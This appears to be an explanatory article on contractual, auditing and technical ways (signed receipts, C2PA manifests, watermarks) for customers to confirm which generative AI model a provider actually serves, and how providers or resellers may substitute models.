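# Documentary and technical controls on which generative AI model answers a request

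## What it means for the approved model to answer a request

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, code or images in reply to a request. Most organisations that use large models buy them as a service, because they lack the specialised hardware and engineers to run them. The customer is the organisation that approves a model and sends requests. The provider is the party that runs the model and returns the responses, though it may not have made the model. A customer usually reviews a particular model before letting staff or software rely on it. The provider then decides which model answers each request, so the customer needs some way to make sure the provider uses the approved one.

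Customers have two broad ways to check that the approved model answers a request. Documentary controls rely on a statement, contract or record made by one of the parties, such as a notice of a new version. Technical verification checks the served model or its computation without relying only on the provider's word. Monitoring controls fall between the two, because the customer watches the provider's conduct or outputs over time and may notice a change, but gets no proof of what ran. All of these controls are of little use until the customer has decided what to check for, and the model's name is a poor criterion.

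### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer has approved an open-weight model for summarising claims. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. The insurer's software sends a request to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider accepts requests for a named model. The request contains the text of the claim, the model's name as a text string, a few settings, and perhaps a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text). The insurer controls everything up to this point and can keep an exact copy of what it sent, but it sees nothing more until the reply arrives. Brückner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, points out that nothing in this exchange proves that the advertised model produced the answer.

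The endpoint may belong to a relay, meaning a reseller or router that passes requests to another provider's endpoint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the relay's operator can rewrite the prompt and settings and choose where to send them, none of which the customer can observe directly. Some of this is ordinary, published practice. OpenRouter, one such relay, states in its *Provider Routing* documentation that by default it sends each request to a provider picked at random, with the odds weighted by price, speed, reliability and similar measures. If the request fails, it tries another provider. Different providers, and even different endpoints of one provider, may run the same named model at different numerical precision. A provider that does not support one of the customer's settings may still receive the request and ignore that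 setting. A customer that knows about the relevant controls can prevent most of this by naming the providers it will accept, disabling fallbacks, filtering by precision and requiring support for every setting.

At the provider, a load balancer spreads requests over many servers. Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025), which describes an add-on to a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, breaks this into steps:

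1. A gateway matches the incoming request to a pool of servers.
2. A second component reads live measurements from the pool, such as queue lengths, memory use and which adapters (small add-on sets of weights) each server has loaded, and picks one server.
3. The gateway forwards the request there.

In the same design, the provider's staff keep a mapping from the public model name to the actual model in the pool. To the client, the rerouting "still feels like a normal single request".

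The chosen server wraps the request in a template, fills in any settings the customer left out, and generates the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reply returns through the gateway and the relay, which may alter it. It includes a field naming the model. In vLLM, a common program for serving models, the operator can set that field to any text with one option. If the operator leaves the option blank, vLLM uses the name or file path of whichever model it loaded. The expected name in this field is therefore only weak evidence that the approved model answered.

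The insurer receives the text, this label, a count of tokens for billing, the time the reply took and, from some providers, the probabilities of individual tokens. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, call this interface the customer's only window into "what was actually served and how much was charged". The exception is a private deployment, common in finance, healthcare and government, where the weights run in an environment the customer controls or audits.

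### The approved configuration

The customer has to approve more than the model's name, because the weights, precision, system prompt, sampling settings and routing rules can each change while the name stays the same. The approved configuration is the set of these that the customer has accepted.

| Part | What it determines | How it can change under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves | The operator loads another model, a fine-tuned variant or a later revision |
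| Precision | How exactly the server stores and computes with the weights | The operator moves from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones |
| System prompt | The standing instructions ahead of every request | The provider or relay adds, replaces or removes text |
| Sampling settings | How the server picks each token from the model's probabilities | A server default fills a gap, or a host ignores the customer's value |
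| Routing rules | Which hosts, servers and fallback models may answer | Someone repoints the name, splits the traffic or adds a fallback |

Model identity means which model produced a response. Model integrity means whether that model is unaltered from the approved version. Quantising the approved model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run, breaks its integrity even though its family name is still accurate.

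Customers are most likely to overlook routing, which is controlled by short settings. Kubernetes' *Inference Model Rewrite* gives an example that randomly sends 90% of requests for a single public model name to version 1 of an adapter and 10% to version 2, so a customer could send the same question twice in a minute and get answers from different versions. Another example sends requests with unrecognised model names to a default model, so a customer who misspells a name gets an answer when they might have expected an error. A single response can also come from more than one version of the weights. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documents an optional label showing which version produced each stretch of tokens in a reply, which would be useful only if the weights can change partway through.

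Sampling defaults are just as easy to miss. vLLM reads a settings file from the model's repository and applies the model maker's recommended values unless the operator turns this off. If the insurer's request does not specify a temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, the file may supply one, and a new version of the file may change it.

Miao and colleagues tested how much these parts matter when the weights stay the same. They asked models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, fifty times for each of five prompts, and compared the pattern of answers with a stored reference. They then altered each model's configuration, using 26 variations in all. When they added instructions about style or answer format, DeepSeek Flash passed as consistent with its own reference in at most 1% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, passing at least 69% of the time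 under minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. An unchanged model can therefore look like a different one from the outside. These figures do not show that the insurer's summaries would get worse, because picking a colour at random is much more sensitive to such changes than summarising a claim.

The five-part description is also coarse. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a formal configuration that adds the tokeniser (which cuts text into tokens), the templates, the stopping rule and several other items. It also lists changes a provider could make unseen to save money, including skipping layers of the model, shortening the context the model reads, cutting its budget for hidden reasoning, and returning a cached answer to a similar earlier request. An approval that records only a name and a version number does not specify the added items or rule out any of these changes.

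A customer should not demand identical output, because batching requests together or running them on different chips causes harmless numerical differences, and most services pick tokens partly at random. Zhou and colleagues therefore define service integrity with a tolerance. For every request in an agreed workload, the distribution of possible outputs must stay within a contractually agreed distance of the contracted model's distribution, and the bill must match the tokens the service actually consumed. This seems a sensible way to define it, but the customer has to negotiate the distance, and there is no standard figure.

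### Why the served configuration departs from the approved one

Model substitution means serving a different model, or a cheaper version of the approved one, under the approved model's name. The obvious motive is money. A dishonest operator can do this for every request, or mix substitutes in with genuine answers to make detection harder. There is fairly good evidence that this happens in the grey market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they obtain it. Of the 24 endpoints checked, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers tested. Zhang and colleagues note that divergent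 answers do not reveal a cause, and that even a fingerprint match with another model does not establish intent. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services in the paper's wider survey, so these rates are weak evidence about an established provider under contract.

Accidental misconfiguration produces the same symptom. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that, in its worst hour, sent 16% of one model's requests to the wrong group of servers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a less clear-cut case, in which a provider under heavy load diverts requests to a less busy variant of the model. The motive may be benign, but if the provider does not disclose the diversion, the customer still gets something other than what it paid for.

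An engineer with access to the provider's systems may edit the system prompt without approval, or point the model's public name at another file. The company may then go on giving false assurances that it believes are true. Zhou and colleagues sort attackers on AI services into six classes. They put the provider and its intermediaries in one class and have no separate class for an employee acting against the employer. The difference between a cheating provider and a rogue employee matters when choosing controls, because a cheating provider will resist inspection and can falsify its own records, while a provider with a rogue employee has good reason to welcome a check that exposes the change.

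The provider is entitled to make some changes. Its terms may let it move a general model name to a newer version, or use a declared fallback model during overload. An insurer that leaves a relay's default routing switched on has in effect accepted that several hosts may answer. A change to the approved configuration is unauthorised if the agreed process did not permit it, whether the change was deliberate or accidental. Changes the provider is entitled to make are not unauthorised, but they can still leave the insurer relying on a model it has not tested.

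All four can look alike to the customer. Miao and colleagues concede that their test cannot tell a swapped model from an added search tool or some other change in the provider's software. Measurements of outputs or weights also cannot show whether a change was permitted, because that depends on what the parties agreed. Even a customer with excellent technical checks therefore needs a written record to compare the results against.

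### Three things people call provenance

Writers on this subject use "provenance" to mean different things, and a supplier can offer good evidence about one when a customer is asking about another.

Content provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was altered, such as a label recording that an AI system generated an image. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) presents it mainly as a safeguard against misinformation and fraud. The paper distinguishes it from model provenance, which means tracing a rebranded or derivative model back to the model it came from. Model provenance in this sense concerns model files and their origins. *Stemma* (2026) proposes a test for model provenance and counts two models as related if they are identical or one derives from the other, regardless of the configuration around them.

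Zhang and colleagues use "model provenance integrity" to mean the link between the model name a service advertises and the system that handles a given request. This is the sense that bears on the insurer's problem. Even if a claim summary is accurately labeled as AI-written and the file on the provider's disk descends from the approved model, the summary could have been written by a 4-bit copy of that model with a system prompt the insurer has never seen.

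### Digests, signatures and nonces

Much of the stronger evidence about models uses three standard tools from cryptography. All of them are simpler than they sound.

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The common SHA-256 method turns any input into 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A file of weights many gigabytes long gets a digest of the same length, so the insurer can compare the file it tested with the file the provider holds without moving either one. A match shows that the two files are the same, but not that the server loaded that file.

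A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a private key. The provider keeps that key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs the message "pay £900" with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If a relay changes the message to "pay £9,000", the check fails. A successful check shows the insurer who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement was true. Song raises this objection to signed receipts for AI responses, because the party issuing the receipt is the one whose cheating the customer hopes to detect.

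A nonce is a fresh random value that stops someone from reusing old evidence. The insurer puts the nonce 83f1c0 in today's request, and the provider has to include it in what it signs. A signed reply recorded yesterday contains yesterday's nonce, so a relay cannot pass it off as new, provided the insurer checks the value.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) combines the three for requests that pass through intermediaries. The issuer, which might be the original provider, signs a digest of the request and the customer's nonce, together with a digest of the response. One option also records which fields the customer left out, so that a gateway cannot add one of them unnoticed. An intermediary permitted to edit the request signs a receipt for its edit. These signatures would expose a relay that rewrote the request or the response. Guan states that they do not prove which weights ran or that no hidden prompt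 existed, so the customer still has to trust the provider about what happens inside its own servers.

### What to ask of each control

Customers should know who produces the evidence that the approved model answered, because this determines what they have to trust. A provider can falsify its evidence or get it wrong by mistake. Evidence from the customer's own tests, a chip maker's key or a mathematical proof requires trust in something other than the provider.

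**Does it cover one response or an average?** With the 90/10 split between two versions, a test over a thousand requests might show that roughly a tenth of the answers come from the other version, but the insurer would still not know which version summarised a disputed claim. An average can also go out of date, as Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes in one measurement period may behave differently in the next.

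Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for AI services of all kinds and found that 30 needed the provider's cooperation, including every defence based on cryptography or special hardware. Customers or application developers could deploy the other 20 alone. Among the defences meant to check that the provider serves the right model and bills correctly, the customer could run only one unaided, a black-box test that statistically compares samples of outputs using only the requests sent and the responses received. Because this test yields an average, a customer that wants proof about individual responses will have to negotiate for it with the provider, preferably before signing the contract.

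## Contracts, supplier assessments and audit rights

A contract is the usual place to settle which model may answer a customer's requests and who pays if a different one does. The *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, July 2024) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, suggests what to put in such contracts and what to check about the supplier. The profile is voluntary, and NIST says not every action suits every organisation. Eight of its actions are relevant to a model run by someone else. The right-hand column below gives the evidence that would satisfy each one for the insurer with the claims summariser.

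| Action | What NIST suggests | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.6-003 | Keep an inventory that includes underlying models, their versions and how staff reach them | A dated register entry naming the model, version and endpoint |
| GV-6.1-004 | Write contracts and service levels that specify quality, security, usage rights and content provenance | A signed agreement with a measurable standard for each |
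| GV-6.1-005 | Assess and monitor suppliers' risks according to the use | A completed assessment for claims summaries, with later reviews |
| GV-6.1-006 | Include a right to evaluate the supplier's processes and standards | The clause itself, and ideally a report from using it |
| GV-6.1-009 | Extend due diligence to generative AI, including alerts and checks against incident databases | A completed questionnaire and the search results |
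| GV-6.2-004 | Establish procedures for continuous monitoring of suppliers' systems in use | A written procedure, and logs showing that staff follow it |
| GV-6.2-007 | Review contracts for clear liability for incidents and system changes, and request notice of serious incidents | A clause saying who bears the loss when a change causes harm |
| MG-3.1-005 | Review model cards and system cards, in which makers describe their models and test results | A dated review note identifying the edition of the card |

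The insurer could produce most of this evidence before sending any requests. Even the action on continuous monitoring specifies "policies and procedures", so a written plan would satisfy the wording, though presumably not the intent.

Some of the evidence also omits parts of the approved configuration. The inventory action covers versions but does not mention numerical precision, system prompts or sampling settings, so the insurer would have to add those fields itself. A model card describes the model as its maker released it, so a company hosting a 4-bit copy can supply the same card as a company hosting the original.

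GV-6.2-007 is the clearest reference to a model changing after purchase, since it gives fine-tuning, drift and decay as examples of system changes. It suggests that the contract assign responsibility for such changes. It also suggests requesting notice of serious incidents, but none of the eight actions includes requesting notice of an ordinary change of model.

### What NIST means by "unauthorized changes"

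The full wording of GV-6.1-005 makes it doubtful that its reference to "unauthorized changes" deals directly with model substitution. The action is for organisations to evaluate and monitor suppliers' performance and their "adherence to content provenance standards and technologies to detect anomalies and unauthorized changes". The assessment also covers supply-chain risk management and legal compliance.

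The sentence can be read narrowly or broadly. In the narrow reading, provenance technologies detect the changes, so the changes are alterations to content, such as an edited image or a document with its label removed. In the broad reading, the purpose of monitoring the supplier as a whole is to detect changes, which would include a change to the model.

The narrow reading fits the rest of the profile better. In a nearby action, GV-6.1-008, NIST asks organisations to keep records of changes that third parties make to content. In another, it pairs analysing content provenance with detecting anomalies in data. When NIST means changes to the system, it says so, as in GV-6.2-007. The broad reading has some support because NIST tags GV-6.1-005 with information security and supply-chain risks as well as information integrity. But NIST also gives GV-6.1-008 a supply-chain tag, so the tags are weak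 evidence.

On the narrow reading, a provider could satisfy this part of the action with good records of how it labels AI-written text, while serving a model the insurer never approved. An insurer that wants its supplier assessment to cover the model should therefore write the approved configuration into its own document rather than rely on a reference to GV-6.1-005.

No action in the profile calls for verifying which model answered each request, though two come close. MS-2.7-005 mentions "model integrity verification", but only in a list of methods whose reliability organisations should measure because they can support content provenance. MS-2.8-003 suggests documenting "each instance where content is generated, modified, or shared", which would produce a history of the content. That history might include a model's name, but the provider would normally supply the name, and the action does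 not call for checking it.

### Change notices

A change-notice clause obliges the provider to tell the customer about certain changes by a certain time. Its value depends on which changes count and when the clock starts. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, adopted a fairly detailed clause in autumn 2026. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy its structure, and describes two separate duties:

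- Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model still runs. The overlap lasts at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- If the contractor identifies a material change that makes the model perform worse or answer less truthfully, or that loosens its safety guardrails, it must notify the government within seven calendar days. The notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found.

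Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, writes that a material increase in biased output also triggers the seven-day notice.

As Zava points out, a deadline that runs from identification gives no advance warning. Suppose the insurer's own contract included the second duty, and its provider moved the claims model from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. If the provider's engineers tested the new version and judged it just as good, they could reasonably decide that no notice was due. If they discovered six weeks later that it dropped exclusions from long policies, notice would be due in the seventh week, and the insurer would have relied on the altered summaries until then. If a single engineer had made the change without telling anyone, the notice period would not start until a colleague found out.

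The clause therefore works for changes the provider knows about, considers harmful and is willing to disclose. The insurer could widen it by dropping the word "material" and requiring advance notice of any change to a listed part of the approved configuration. A provider with thousands of customers on one shared service would probably resist, because it would have to send thousands of notices each time it adjusted a server default. The wider clause is easier to agree on for a private deployment.

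Intermediaries weaken the notice further. When another company controls a model's retirement, the GSA clause requires the contractor only to pass on the notice within five business days of receiving it and to make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. Zava suggests asking to see the original notice. An intermediary cannot promise its customers more warning than it gets, so a customer that negotiates 30 days' notice with one may find that the actual period depends on a contract it has never seen.

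Notice is also of little use to a customer that cannot test the new model. Zava advises running the old and new models on the same cases while both are available, and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task. The customer should keep control of the cases and of how the results are judged. The insurer might prepare a few hundred old claims, with summaries that its own staff have marked, before any notice arrives.

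### Audits and assurance reports

An audit right lets the customer, or someone it appoints, examine the provider's work. The clause normally sets how much notice the customer must give, how often it may audit, what it may examine and who pays. NIST's version covers the supplier's "processes and standards", so an auditor can ask how the provider approves a new model version and read the written procedure. Whether the auditor may also inspect a running server or compute the digest of the loaded weights depends on further wording in the contract.

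With broad access, an auditor could choose a date, take the provider's list of model deployments and trace each one to an approval. The auditor could also compare the digest of the weights file with the one the insurer recorded at approval, and read the current routing rules. These checks give strong evidence about the provider's habits and the file it held on the day of the audit. For earlier requests, the auditor depends on logs that the provider wrote and kept. If the insurer audits for one week a year, with a month's warning, it observes nothing directly in the other 51 weeks, and a dishonest provider has time to prepare.

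Large providers cannot easily host an audit team from each customer, so many offer an assurance report instead. In the United States, accountants write these reports under professional rules called SSAE. NIST lists SSAE reports among the documents a customer can request, along with software bills of materials (lists of the components in a product). The best-known kind of assurance report is the SOC 2 report. A Type 1 report covers whether a company had designed suitable controls at a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months to a year. The accountant reads policies, interviews staff and tests a sample of events.

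Sampling limits what the accountant can find. Imagine that a provider made 300 changes to its servers in a year, that three of them lacked approval, and that the accountant examined 25 chosen at random. The chance that all three escaped the sample is about 77%:

(275 × 274 × 273) ÷ (300 × 299 × 298) ≈ 0.77

An accountant who checks a sample of changes can catch unapproved ones only if they appear in the list the sample comes from. An engineer who bypasses the approval system may leave no entry in that list, though a good accountant will compare it with other records, such as the servers' own logs.

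The insurer also has to check the scope of the SOC 2 report. The standard criteria include change management but don't specifically cover which weights answer a request. A relay's report may exclude the controls of the companies that run the models, in which case the customer needs their reports too. Each report covers a period that has already ended. For the months since then, the customer usually gets a short letter from the provider's management stating that nothing important has changed.

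According to Zava, the GSA clause lets the government test the live system, set up as its staff use it, with its own automated benchmarks. This is more useful than a review of processes. The contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces needed. Zava suggests trying this during the pilot, because tests on a separate demonstration endpoint reveal little about the service that staff will use. Will reports that the government may also suspend its use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. A customer with both rights can gather its own evidence and act on it without first proving a breach. However, the benchmarks measure how the system behaves, so a substitute that scored as well as the approved model would pass.

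### Service levels and routing records

A service level agreement sets a target, the period over which it is measured, and a remedy for missing it, usually a credit against the next bill. Common targets are availability and speed. A provider that promises 99.9% availability can be offline for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month without missing its target. These targets are almost useless for detecting model substitution, and a speed target may even encourage it, since a smaller or more heavily quantised model often replies faster.

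A quality target is better, though it leaves a good deal of room. Say the approved model produces an acceptable claim summary 97% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 87% of the time, and the contract requires 95% over each month. The provider could send a fifth of all requests to the substitute and still meet the target:

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 87% = 95%

A stricter target would shrink this margin, but some margin must remain because the approved model's own score will vary from month to month.

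Of the contract terms, a requirement for routing records comes closest to providing evidence about a single response. Zava explains that for agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps, the GSA clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions, retrieval sources and model routing decisions that the system recorded. The government must be able to obtain this through a documented interface. With an equivalent term, the insurer could look up a disputed summary and see which model the provider's system had logged for it. That would expose a misconfigured fallback, and perhaps an engineer's unauthorized model change if the engineer had overlooked the log.

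The requirement applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor may develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an interim arrangement. Zava therefore recommends retrieving one summary during the pilot to see what is missing. The provider also produces the record itself, so a provider willing to swap the model could still log the approved model's name.

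### Monitoring between audits

NIST suggested continuous monitoring in 2024 but did not set out a method. Its later publication on the subject, AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), mainly lists unsolved problems. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees from companies, universities and other organisations. It is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails.

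Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. None of these is specifically for checking whether the approved model is still the one running. A substitution would most likely show up in the first category, as a fall in quality. Participants said they lacked good reference answers to measure quality against, and organisations needed to establish baselines and decide how large a deviation should trigger a review.

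Several of the other problems directly affect bought-in models. Participants said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features against policy before they went live. They could see little of how outside applications used data and model outputs. Even a willing provider may be unable to share its activity logs, because they contain personal data or because it has promised other customers confidentiality. This obstacle applies to audits as well as monitoring, so the insurer should ask about it before relying on a right to inspect logs.

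Attendees also left basic questions open. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another asked how monitoring differs from an audit. A third asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. A contract that promises only "continuous monitoring" could therefore mean a daily test or a quarterly meeting. The insurer should write down who runs which test, how often, and what score requires action.

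### What the law requires of suppliers

Some suppliers must document their models whatever the contract says. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation includes the model's capabilities, limitations, architecture and licence. Makers of many freely licensed open models are exempt. The documentation helps the insurer choose and understand a model, but the duty to provide it does not require the maker, or a separate company that hosts the model, to show which version answered a particular request.

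Financial firms have stronger audit rights. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks and most insurers. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm rights of access, inspection and audit, and must require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. The parties may agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect the supplier's other clients. An insurer would have to decide whether summarising claims is a critical or important function, and a tool that only saves reading time might not support one.

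US bank supervisors have relied more on guidance. In 2011 they told banks to validate vendors' models even when the vendor kept the workings secret, and to give more weight to tests of the results in those cases. Joint 2023 guidance on third-party relationships covers due diligence, contract terms such as audit rights, and continuing oversight. Neither document deals specifically with checking which generative model produced an answer.

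The GSA clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, made federal purchasing terms much more specific. Will explains that GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing rules, so it operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. It overrides conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours.

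Contractors show that they comply by passing the terms on to subcontractors, collecting written assurances from them and keeping records of due diligence, all of which is documentary evidence. The main exception is the government's right to run its own benchmarks, which produces evidence only if the government uses it.

Passing terms down the supply chain was one of the disputed points. Commenting on the June draft, the contractors' association PSC (2026) called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The objection has some merit, because a company that publishes weights may have no contract with the businesses that later run them. GSA narrowed the final version so that the duties reach only subcontractors that handle government data. This seems appropriate for controlling which model answers, since the company running the server, and usually not the original developer,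 decides which model to load.

### Why customers still need these controls

A contract can settle questions that no test of the model could answer, such as whether the provider was entitled to make a change and what happens to the customer's data after the contract ends. Zava notes that the GSA clause requires contractors to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and to document the deletion. The insurer cannot confirm from outside that every backup has been deleted, but it can ask to see the format of the deletion record before signing the contract and sue if the record proves false.

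Documentary controls also work with closed models. The maker of a closed model keeps its weights secret, so the customer can't inspect them or run a trusted copy for comparison. The customer can still obtain change notices, an assurance report and a promise about routing, and have all three in place on the first day of service. These controls work particularly well against accidents and rogue employees, because a provider's change-management system is designed to catch both.

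The contract works mainly as a deterrent against a provider that cheats on purpose, and its effect depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose a provider saves £20,000 a month by serving a 4-bit copy of the approved model, and the insurer has a one-in-twenty chance of discovering this in any month. Cheating is worthwhile unless discovery costs the provider at least £400,000, which is £20,000 divided by 0.05. A service credit of £10,000, or 10% of a £100,000 monthly bill, would not deter the provider even if discovery were certain.

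Contracts often limit the larger remedies too. Will reports that GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. The insurer can negotiate for damages and a right to terminate, so that the provider loses more if it is caught. It can also make discovery more likely by running its own tests. If these would catch the substitution in one month out of two, a penalty of just over £40,000 would be enough to deter it.

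## Content provenance: signed metadata, watermarks and what they say about the model

When a provider labels its output, the customer can check the label on every response without waiting for an audit. Signed metadata travels with a file and records its origin. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. Both are mainly meant to help people recognise AI-generated material, but signed metadata can also include a model's name, so a customer might take it, perhaps wrongly, as evidence of which model ran.

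Suppose the insurer has also approved an image model that draws diagrams of road accidents for claim files. The diagrams are JPEG files, which can carry signed metadata, but the claim summaries are plain text, for which a watermark is a more practical label.

### Making and checking a signed manifest

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA's *Content Credentials*. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standards body that calls each signed record a manifest. For one of the insurer's diagrams, the provider's software would make a manifest like this:

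1. It computes a digest of the image file, leaving out the bytes that the manifest itself will occupy. An example from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes software for the standard, leaves out 51,179 bytes.
2. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), those for a new AI image must include the time of creation, the tool's name and a code meaning that AI generated the image.
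3. It puts the digests of all the assertions, including the one that holds the image's digest, into a single record.
4. It signs this record with a private key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation. It can also get a time-stamp from a separate authority.
5. It embeds the finished manifest in the JPEG or stores it in a separate file.

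To check the diagram, the insurer's software confirms that the certificate leads back to an authority on its trust list and looks for any sign that the authority has revoked it. It then verifies the signature and the time-stamp, and recomputes the digests of each assertion and of the image. If anyone has changed a pixel since signing, the image's digest will not match.

An insurer may keep claim files for years, and a manifest without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the certificate expires. With a time-stamp, the software checks that the certificate was valid when the provider signed.

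If an employee later crops the diagram, an editing program that supports the standard adds a second manifest, which refers to the first by its digest, describes the edit, and can record which part of the image changed. A program that ignores the standard may delete the existing manifest or leave it in place with a digest that no longer matches the image.

The digest also may not cover the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the standard, notes that C2PA guarantees detection only of changes outside an "exclusion range". Since May 2025 the specification has let signers exclude ordinary metadata sections as well as the manifest. If the provider does this, someone could change the caption stored in the file and the image would still pass. The specification treats extra exclusions as information to report, not as grounds for failing the file, so the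 insurer should set its software to flag them.

### What a manifest can record about the model

An optional assertion called an AI disclosure describes the model. Only the type of model is required, as shown in the schema that Google (2026) published for its own software. The model's name and identifier are optional, as are fields for the degree of human oversight and the scientific subject. The schema has no dedicated field for a digest of the weights or for their numerical precision.

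Other parts of a manifest can cover more of the approved configuration. C2PA explains how to record the prompt, random seed and generation settings as inputs to the image. The insurer could then compare the recorded prompt with the one it sent, which could expose a relay that had rewritten it. However, C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data, and prompts about a road accident often will.

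The standard also allows others to define their own assertions, so the insurer could ask the provider to add a digest of the weights. The insurer could then compare it with the digest of a file signed by the model's maker, which is a separate control. The digest would identify the weights far more precisely than a name does, but the insurer would still rely solely on the provider's software for the claim that those weights had run.

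The C2PA white paper (2025) explains that credentials show only whether provenance data is well formed and free from tampering, not whether it is "true". According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), C2PA's certification programme verifies that software and certificate authorities conform to the specification. Certified software can still sign the wrong model name if it copies the name from an outdated settings file.

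### Watermarks in text

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word and normally picks among them at random. The watermark derives that randomness from a secret key and the few preceding words, so someone with the key can later check whether the word choices fit the key.

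In a simplified version of SynthID-Text, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token as usual, and the software draws two candidates from those probabilities. The software then uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to score each candidate 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key. The software keeps the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie. The full method uses more candidates and compares them over several rounds.

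To test a passage, the detector uses the key to score every token again. If *T* is the number of tokens and *G* is the number that score 1, the detection statistic is:

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2)

In unmarked text, about half the tokens score 1, so *z* is close to zero. In marked text, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time when the two candidates differ, and half the time when they are the same token. If they differ at half the positions, 62.5% of tokens score 1. A marked passage of 200 tokens would have about 125 that score 1, giving a *z* of 3.5, which fewer than one unmarked passage in 3,000 would reach. A marked passage of 48 tokens would have about 30, giving a *z* of 1.7, which roughly one unmarked passage in 20 would reach.

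The insurer's claim summaries would be hard to test for the watermark because they are short and full of names, dates and amounts. Anthropic notes that the watermark is sparser in factual passages because the model has fewer acceptable words to choose from.

Even a clear result would not show which Claude model was used. If the insurer had approved Claude Opus 5.5, a positive test would show only that Claude had probably been involved, which is all Anthropic says its key can establish. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark, including Claude Haiku 5.5. A provider that replaced Opus with Haiku or changed the system prompt would therefore still pass the test.

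The test would be more useful against a reseller that passes off another company's model as Claude, as some of the shadow APIs may do. If dozens of long replies had no detectable watermark, the insurer would have good reason to suspect a substitution. It would first have to rule out other explanations. For example, some older Claude models may not carry the mark reliably when the customer changes the temperature. The insurer would also need access to the detector, which is in private preview. Anthropic offers it to regulators, researchers and similar bodies, and to selected businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with EU law.

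The insurer's summarising model is open-weight, so whoever runs the server controls the watermark. The watermarking method works on the probabilities from any language model, so a provider with the key could put the same watermark on a substitute model's output.

### Watermarks in images

An image watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels. In one common design, a trained network encodes a string of bits by making changes too small to see. A second network reads the bits back, and the detector counts how many match the expected string. With a 48-bit string, an unmarked image would match about 24 bits by chance, and the probability that it would match 41 or more is about one in three million. A detector that requires 41 matches could therefore still identify a marked image after editing had corrupted seven of the bits.

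The C2PA specification allows a watermark to hold a reference to a manifest in an online repository, so someone who receives an image without its manifest can look the manifest up. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining the two because a manifest can describe an edit precisely but may be lost when someone takes a screenshot, while a watermark, which carries less information, can last longer.

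*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove manifests. This is a serious problem for people who see an image on social media, but it matters less to the insurer, which receives each file directly from the endpoint and can check it before any other software touches it. If the contract requires a manifest on every image, a missing one needs an explanation; otherwise, the insurer can infer very little from its absence.

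### NIST's provenance actions

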